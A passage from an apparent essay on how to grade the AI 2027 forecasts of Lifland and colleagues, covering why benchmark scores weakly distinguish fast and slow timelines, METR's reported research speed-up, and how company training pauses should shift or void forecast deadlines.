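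Epoch's results support the same conclusion. If people who expect the transition soon and people who expect it late make similar predictions about test scores, the scores can't show which group is right. A result with a 60% chance on the first view and a 50% chance on the second would favour the first by only 1.2 to 1. Epoch notes that Lifland's disagreement with Ege Erdil, who expects the transition to take decades, is largely about how well benchmarks indicate progress towards it. Even in RE-Bench, which METR designed to track the automation of AI research, the tasks are much tidier than those in real research.

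One reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts described AI 2027 as two stories, an ordinary one that runs until early 2027 and an extraordinary one that follows. If the first story proves accurate, that is little evidence for the second. Second Thoughts had said that fast and slow forecasts would not diverge until very capable AI existed. Lifland thought this was overstated and expected useful evidence to appear earlier for anyone who looked carefully, and the newsletter softened its wording.

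Lifland seems to be right, provided the evidence is about AI doing research. The speed-up that METR reported was very unlikely under his own group's models, so if METR is right, its report is much stronger evidence than any test score. Tadepalli points out that people who expect a long wait for superintelligence often think AI will have trouble collecting data in other fields, and METR's report should not change their minds about that, because it is evidence only about the automation of AI research.

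### When a slowdown excuses a missed date

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts apply only if there is "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In August, the project had admitted that its supplementary materials implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some of the authors were assuming there would be none. From then on, it based all its forecasts on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Graders can't use the new condition to excuse a forecast made before August, at least if its author was already allowing for delays.

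AI companies slowed down in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models. Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Lifland and colleagues published their forecasts after these pauses, and METR measured the speed-up at Anthropic in the same months. If the events forecast for 2027 don't happen that year, the pauses will be a poor excuse, unless one lasts much longer than anyone could have known in November.

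If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and the companies have not slowed down further, the forecast has failed. It has also failed if a chip shortage or a lack of money stalls progress, since nobody chose that slowdown. If the whole industry stops training frontier models in March 2027 and doesn't start again that year, the forecast is void.

A short pause should move the deadline instead of cancelling it. If every leading company stops for two months, the judge can wait until the end of February 2028. If only one company stops, the others can still build a superhuman AI researcher, and by the project's own account the leader is no more than about two months ahead, so the pause should delay the first such system by two months at most. If the system arrives in 2027 despite a slowdown, the forecast should still count as correct.

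The timing of a pause also matters. Suppose companies agree to pause in November 2027, when AI can do only what the forecasters had expected of it in February of that year. Progress was already nine months behind the forecast, so a judge should not blame the pause for that delay.

Setting aside forecasts interrupted by a halt can also skew the overall record, because companies and governments are most likely to call a halt when AI is advancing alarmingly fast, which is when forecasts of an early transition are most likely to be right. Lifland and colleagues are calling for a pause because of what they expect in 2027. If a pause happens, nobody will be able to check their date, but a judge could still grade their forecast of the pace of progress up to the pause.
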